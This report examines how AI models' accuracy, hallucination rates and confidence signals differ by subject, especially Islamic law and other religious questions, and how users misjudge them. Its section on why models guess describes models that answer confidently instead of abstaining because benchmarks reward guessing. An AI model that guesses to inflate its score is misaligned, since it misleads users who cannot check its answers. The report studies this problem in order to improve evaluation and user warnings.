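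The humanities domain is also a narrow sample. All the questions are in English, and many sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues chose the six domains partly for their economic importance, noting that together they account for 44% of American wages. One example question in their grading instructions is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in the theory of knowledge (Carl Ginet). A model could answer many such questions and still be unable to identify when its reading of a poem or a hadith is doubtful.

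### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. The table shows results from the current version of the test, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the leaderboard. The numbers of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the other published figures.

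| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22 | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same index, but Fable gets 20 more questions right out of 100. When Fable gives an answer, however, it is wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with about one time in 25 for Argon. Users who can check the answers might therefore prefer Fable, but Argon would be safer for those who can't.

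GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50% in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate leaves out every question a model got right, so these figures don't mean that more than half of the models' answers were false. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. If that means it beat Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68%, it answered at most 19% of all questions wrongly. The article gives no hallucination rate for Fable 5.2.

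None of these results are comparable with those from 2025, because the questions have changed. Artificial Analysis says it removed those that had become too easy and corrected or replaced others, and that the current version has 3,000. The firm also gives no unscaled scores by domain for the newer models, so readers cannot tell from these results whether GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often in history than in physics.

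### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets a fifth of them right. If the test counts only correct answers, the model that guesses scores 68 and the one that abstains scores 60.

| | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
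|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong | 0 | 32 |
| Abstained | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 68% |
| Index with a penalty for errors | 60 | 36 |

A developer who compares the models by accuracy will pick the one that guesses, although that model has no more knowledge and makes 32 errors that the other avoids. If developers keep choosing training methods this way, post-training will reinforce confident guessing.

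A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *w* points and an abstention earns nothing, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns on average

q − w(1 − q),

which is above zero only if *q* is greater than w / (1 + w). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. The *AA-Omniscience* index sets *w* at 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 33%. For questions where an error does serious harm, a penalty of 9 would raise it to 90%.

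Google's models are evidence that a developer can change how much its models guess. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the index and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. These figures imply a hallucination rate of more than 80%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon a year later. The questions changed in between, but that is unlikely to account for such a large drop. It isn't clear what Google changed, so this doesn't prove that scoring rules caused the earlier guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* gives more direct evidence that scoring rules affect guessing, because wrong answers became less common when models were rewarded for saying "I don't know".

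The incentive to guess remains. Even Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding hallucinations in its overall ranking of models.

A model with the same hallucination rate in two subjects is less safe to use in the one it knows less about, because it gives more wrong answers there. Suppose a model answers 90% of science questions and 60% of questions on religious law correctly. If its hallucination rate is 80% in both, meaning that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer in 80% of the remaining cases, it will give 8 wrong answers per 100 questions in science and 32 in religious law.

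### Confidence by subject on MMLU

A model's low confidence can also warn users that its answer may be wrong. Cacioli asked 33 models for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with every MMLU answer, then calculated how well, on average, the ratings distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones in each of six groups of subjects.

| Subject group | Confidence discrimination |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
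| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The models made the most mistakes in applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, but these were also the subjects where their confidence best indicated whether an answer was correct. Accuracy in a subject is therefore a poor guide to how well models recognise their errors in it.

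After Cacioli corrected for the number of comparisons between groups, the only statistically significant differences were the leads of applied subjects over social and moral subjects, the humanities, natural science and formal reasoning. The humanities' lead of 0.026 over natural science could easily be chance.

Cacioli suggests that answers in applied subjects often depend on a specific fact that a model either knows or doesn't, whereas a chain of reasoning can seem plausible at every step and still end in a wrong answer. He did not test this explanation. He also didn't prompt the models to reason before answering, and their confidence on formal reasoning questions might be more informative if they reasoned first.

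The results for individual models are too imprecise to guide a choice between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 in applied subjects but 0.485 in natural science, no better than chance. But when Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, a model's pattern across the six groups in one half poorly predicted its pattern in the other, with a typical correlation of only 0.16. Good models make few errors, which leaves little to compare, and GLM-5's score in the humanities depends on just three wrong answers.

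A small mistake in processing the answers can also distort the results. In the first version of the study, GPT-oss-120B scored 0.530 overall, close to chance. Cacioli's software had recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one, which happened 980 times for this model. Without those values, the score was 0.800.

Newer models can improve on this measure without getting better at doubting their wrong answers. Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of these errors by Gemma 3 27B, but was almost as confident as the older model in the errors that remained. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's, but its confidence in the remaining errors was 7.9 points lower, so of the two comparisons only this one is good evidence that the newer model is better at signalling when it may be wrong.

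### A second study, using trivia

Cacioli's other study found confidence least informative in science and technology. It used different models, different questions and a different measure of confidence. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote short answers to 5,000 trivia questions. Cacioli did not ask how sure they were. He used the average probability that each model had assigned to the tokens of its own answer, and calculated

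score = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct),

where *H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right and *I* is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the confidence is known. The imaginary Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1.

| Domain | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Base | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
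| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Science and technology came last for all four models, even when Cacioli included popular culture and sports.

These confidence signals can be useful even when they are far from perfect. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% when only the most confident half of its answers was kept. Gemma-2-9B's confidence was the least informative overall, but the same filter still raised its accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1%.

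The four models are small and old, and leading models may behave differently. When people checked a sample of answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, 18.4% were right. If such grading mistakes were more common in science, they could have lowered the science scores more than the others.

Neither study found that models' errors are harder to spot in the humanities, as the common belief that models are less reliable there would imply. The trivia results suggest that errors are harder to spot in science, while the larger MMLU study found no clear difference between the humanities and natural science. One researcher did both studies, so other groups should repeat them before anyone concludes that models' confidence is less informative in science.

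### Would the results hold for religious rulings?

Multiple-choice results may not carry over to written religious rulings. A model given four options can compare them, and its confidence may mainly reflect how much better one looks than the others. When it has to write a ruling without options, it might never produce the correct one as an alternative, so nothing would lower its confidence in the ruling it gives.

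A written ruling can also be partly right. If a model lists six conditions for a contract and states 80% confidence in the whole list, the user can't tell which condition to check. If the question doesn't name a school of law, the confidence is ambiguous, because a model could have 95% confidence in the Hanafi position and no information about which school the user follows.

How a researcher asks for confidence can also change the result. Twenty of the models in the Cacioli study of MMLU took another test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Their confidence discrimination scores on the two tests had zero correlation. The tests differed in questions as well as format, but a model that gives useful confidence scores on an exam might not give useful warnings elsewhere.

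Language is another complication, because Fanar abstained far more often in Arabic than in English when Atif and colleagues gave it the same strong warning. A test of confidence on religious rulings would therefore need written answers in each language people use, questions that name the school, and a separate measure of confidence for each part of the ruling.

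## How should differences between subjects be communicated?

A published comparison should name the model, the language and the kind of question, because a statement about a whole subject is usually wrong for some models. A chatbot's warnings are more useful on the claims most likely to be wrong than on every answer about religion or history. People need these warnings because they are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

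### What people ask about religion

OpenAI analyzed requests about religion made to ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026. According to The Christian Post, there were roughly 70 million such requests a week. Of these, 45% concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism.

Religion is a small part of what people ask ChatGPT about. Users sent it over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If one request is roughly one message, religion makes up about 0.4% of the total, though the request and message counts come from different periods.

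About 22 million of the weekly requests were for help studying religious texts. Another 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity were about Bible passages, which suggests more than 10 million a week. Yet researchers have published far less on how accurately models answer questions about the Bible than about the Quran.

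OpenAI concludes that people use AI to deepen their faith rather than replace it, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. Topic counts can't show this, because a question about a psalm looks the same whether or not the person also asks a pastor. Christian Today also points out that some people may be asking about a religion other than their own.

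The five religions account for only 86% of the requests. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) objects in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* that OpenAI's report does not explain clearly how the company recognises and counts requests about minority faiths, such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. A developer that used these figures to decide which religions to test could easily overlook the small ones.

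### Do people expect good answers in one subject to carry over to another?

People sometimes expect a model that does well in one subject to do well in another, but less so than one might think. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including all 57 MMLU subjects. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

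For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether the other would be answered correctly. The researchers then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to lower expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom hardly affected expectations for arithmetic.

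People can misjudge how a model will do even on closely related questions. Those who saw a correct answer about Hume's theory of morality became more confident that the model could say which of two actions was clearly wrong, but Llama-2 70B answered the Hume question correctly and the question about the two actions incorrectly. Someone could make the same mistake about religion. GPT-5 often failed to list a ruling's conditions on *IslamicLegalBench*, but a person who sees a model explain a ruling well could assume it can also list the conditions.

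Vafa and colleagues also warn that stronger models can create false confidence when errors are costly. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers using

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the person's belief that the answer is right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, which suits someone who relies on a model when it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569). With α at 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, it had the worst (0.379). But the other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392, and the beliefs came from BERT's predictions rather than from people using these models. This is weak evidence that a better model is more dangerous.

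A newer experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), found that people's estimates of an AI system's accuracy carried over more clearly from one task to the next. In it, 240 people used what appeared to be one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted the system's answers to fix its accuracy in each task. Each extra 10 percentage points in people's final estimate of its accuracy in one task went with 3 to 4 extra points in their first estimate for the next. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the system was 90% accurate would therefore start the next task with an estimate about 9 to 12 points higher than someone who believed it was 60% accurate.

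People also revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. If a run of mistakes should have lowered an estimate from 90% to 70%, people would typically have lowered it to about 80%. A user who has had months of good help with code may therefore need to see many errors in answers about religious law before becoming cautious enough. This is an extrapolation, because none of the three tasks involved religion or the humanities.

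People may make poor predictions partly because they judge models by human standards. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier study by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a model. In Islamic law, this assumption would lead them to trust the lists and doubt the explanations, even though the explanations are more reliable.

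### Longer answers seem more reliable

People also trust long answers more than short ones, even when the extra text doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers with explanations from three models. Each person saw 40 questions from either MMLU or a trivia collection and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

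The table compares the confidence discrimination of the models with that of the participants who read their ordinary explanations. The models' confidence is the probability they assigned to their own answers. Participants could not see these probabilities.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, MMLU | 0.746 | 0.602 |
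| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Chance is 0.5, so the explanations did little to help readers spot errors. The models had much better information about their own errors than their explanations conveyed.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in the long ones but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). Across the three models, discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

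On the MMLU questions, people believed the models were more accurate than they were. The experiment used old models, and it may exaggerate this overconfidence because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the selected questions right, and someone used to a chatbot that is usually correct could reasonably have expected more.

Asking the same question again may not protect users either. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), earlier research found that people notice the consistency of a model's answers more than their correctness. If a model invents the same hadith twice, users could therefore trust the model more the second time.

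### What developers publish

Even fairly detailed figures from a developer can hide a gap between subjects. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives separate *Global MMLU* results for each language, but each result combines all the subjects. Suppose a model loses 12 points on humanities questions in Yoruba and none in other subjects. If the humanities make up a third of the test, its Yoruba score falls by 4 points, the same as if it had lost 4 points in every subject.

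A developer could publish a table of scores by subject and language with very little work, since the questions in *Global MMLU* already have subject labels. The table would not cover religious rulings, which need a separate test.

OpenAI's figures on religious use show how often people ask about each religion, but the accounts in The Christian Post and Christian Today do not report how often the answers were right. A company that can sort its requests by religion could also write similar questions and have scholars in each tradition check its models' answers.

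Outside groups have begun to test leading models on religion, but not always for accuracy. The AllFaith consortium took its questions from ChatGPT transcripts and from contributors in faith communities, according to Baylor University, and measured whether the answers mentioned religion. Axios reports that the consortium's researchers want models to aim for "calibration", meaning that they recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. Because the word usually means something else, anyone praising a model's "calibration on religion" in a report would need to define it.

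### What a useful report contains

A score means little without the conditions of the test. The example below describes GPT-5's results on *IslamicLegalBench*.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Islamic law, from 38 legal texts, most of them Sunni |
| Language | English |
| Format | 718 questions with written answers |
| Model and date | GPT-5, in a study from 2026 |
| Search | Off |
| Accuracy | 77.0% fully correct, plus or minus 3.1 points, or 67.65% if each of the 13 tasks counts equally |
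| Wrong answers | 21.25% wrong or containing something invented, by the study's own definition |
| Abstentions | Below 4% on average |
| Answer key and grading | Reference answers from the legal texts; o3 graded, and two experts also graded 140 of the harder answers |
| Results by task | 93.6% for whether a book covers a topic, 47.1% for listing conditions |

The results by task may matter most to a user. Someone who wants to know the conditions for a contract should rely on the 47.1%, not on either overall score. A full report would also give the model's exact version and the test date, since developers can change a model without changing its name.

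A comparison should give these details for both subjects, along with the size and direction of the gap. It should list untested subjects as "not tested" instead of leaving them out. Otherwise a reader who sees a list of errors about Islam and none about Judaism might conclude that the model is safer on Jewish law.

### Rewriting a misleading headline

"AI is bad at religion" is too vague to be right or wrong. "AI" could mean any of the 26 models in *IslamicMMLU*, whose overall scores ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%. "Religion" would mostly mean Islam, and "bad" implies a standard that the headline doesn't give. A more accurate version is:

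**Leading AI models know the Quran's text but often miss details of Islamic law**

*In early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash answered 99.3% of multiple-choice questions about the Quran correctly in Arabic, and 89.1% of those about Islamic law. In a separate test in English, GPT-5 had to write its answers without search. It got 77% fully right, but only 47% when asked to list the conditions for a contract or ruling.*

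The headline shouldn't add "worse than at science", because neither test included science questions. If a test covers both subjects, the headline should name the model. On *SuperGPQA*, "AI is worse at history than science" would be true of o3-mini, which scored 25 points lower in history, but false of GPT-4o, which scored 12 points higher.

Small errors in wording matter too. The Christian Post reported in a headline that "most" religious requests to ChatGPT are about Islam, but the figure in the article is 45%. Islam was the most common religion in the requests, but fewer than half were about it.

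### Ways of warning users within an answer

A chatbot can warn users in several ways, each suited to a different problem.

| Warning | Example | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | "I'm not sure this list of conditions is complete." | Facts the model may not recall |
| Checked quotation | A verse copied from a database, with its chapter and number | Scripture and hadith |
| Naming the tradition | "This is the Hanafi view. The other three Sunni schools disagree." | Disputed rulings |
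| Referral | "Ask a scholar who knows your situation before you act on this." | Decisions with serious consequences |

Stating uncertainty in the answer has the best experimental support. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and trusted it most when it began with "I am sure". When the wording matched the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this matching by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to fit, so the method still needs a live test. It also depends on the model's confidence being a useful guide to whether its answer is right, which it is only to a limited extent.

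However, the matched warnings did not help people choose more correct answers themselves, probably because most participants knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning should therefore come with a way to check the answer, because it gives users reason to doubt the answer without supplying a better one.

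Software such as Fanar-Sadiq's can copy a verse exactly, and the reference lets the user read the verse in context. But a genuine verse may not support the ruling it accompanies. Earlier studies summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* found that explanations can increase people's reliance on a model. If quotations have the same effect, they could make a wrong ruling more convincing.

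A ruling can be accurate and still not apply to the person who asked, so it helps to name the tradition it comes from. A Maliki user who reads "this is the Hanafi view" knows to ask for the Maliki one. But the label can be wrong, because models sometimes attribute one school's ruling to another.

Referring users to a scholar fits OpenAI's position that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". It is most useful when the answer depends on personal circumstances or when a mistake could harm someone. But a scholar may not be able to advise on using the chatbot. The Christian Post cites Barna Group research in which practising Christians wanted their pastors' guidance on using AI, but only about 12% of pastors felt prepared to give it.

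Steyvers and colleagues did not test quotations, named traditions or referrals. A fair comparison would show people the same right and wrong rulings with each kind of warning, let them look things up, and measure how often they reached the right ruling.

### The case against blanket warnings

People often object that if every religious answer carries the same warning, users will learn to ignore it. The experiments above don't test this, because people paid to judge 40 answers probably read more carefully than someone in a hurry. But even if everyone reads the warning, it can't help them find the errors, and it casts doubt on the correct answers too.

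Developers can also put blanket warnings on the wrong subjects. In Cacioli's MMLU study, the models' error rate was more than twice as high in applied and professional subjects as in the humanities. A developer who followed the common belief that models are less reliable in the humanities, and put warnings only there, would have left out the subjects where the models made more errors.

Warnings about a single religion can also be unfair. Most of the detailed tests concern Islam, so if developers warned users only where researchers had measured errors, most of the warnings would be about Islam. Users might then assume that answers about Christianity or Hinduism were more reliable, when researchers have tested them less. It would be fairer to base warnings on the type of claim, so that a list of conditions from a Hanafi manual and one from a medieval Jewish law code carried the same warning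 until tests showed a difference.
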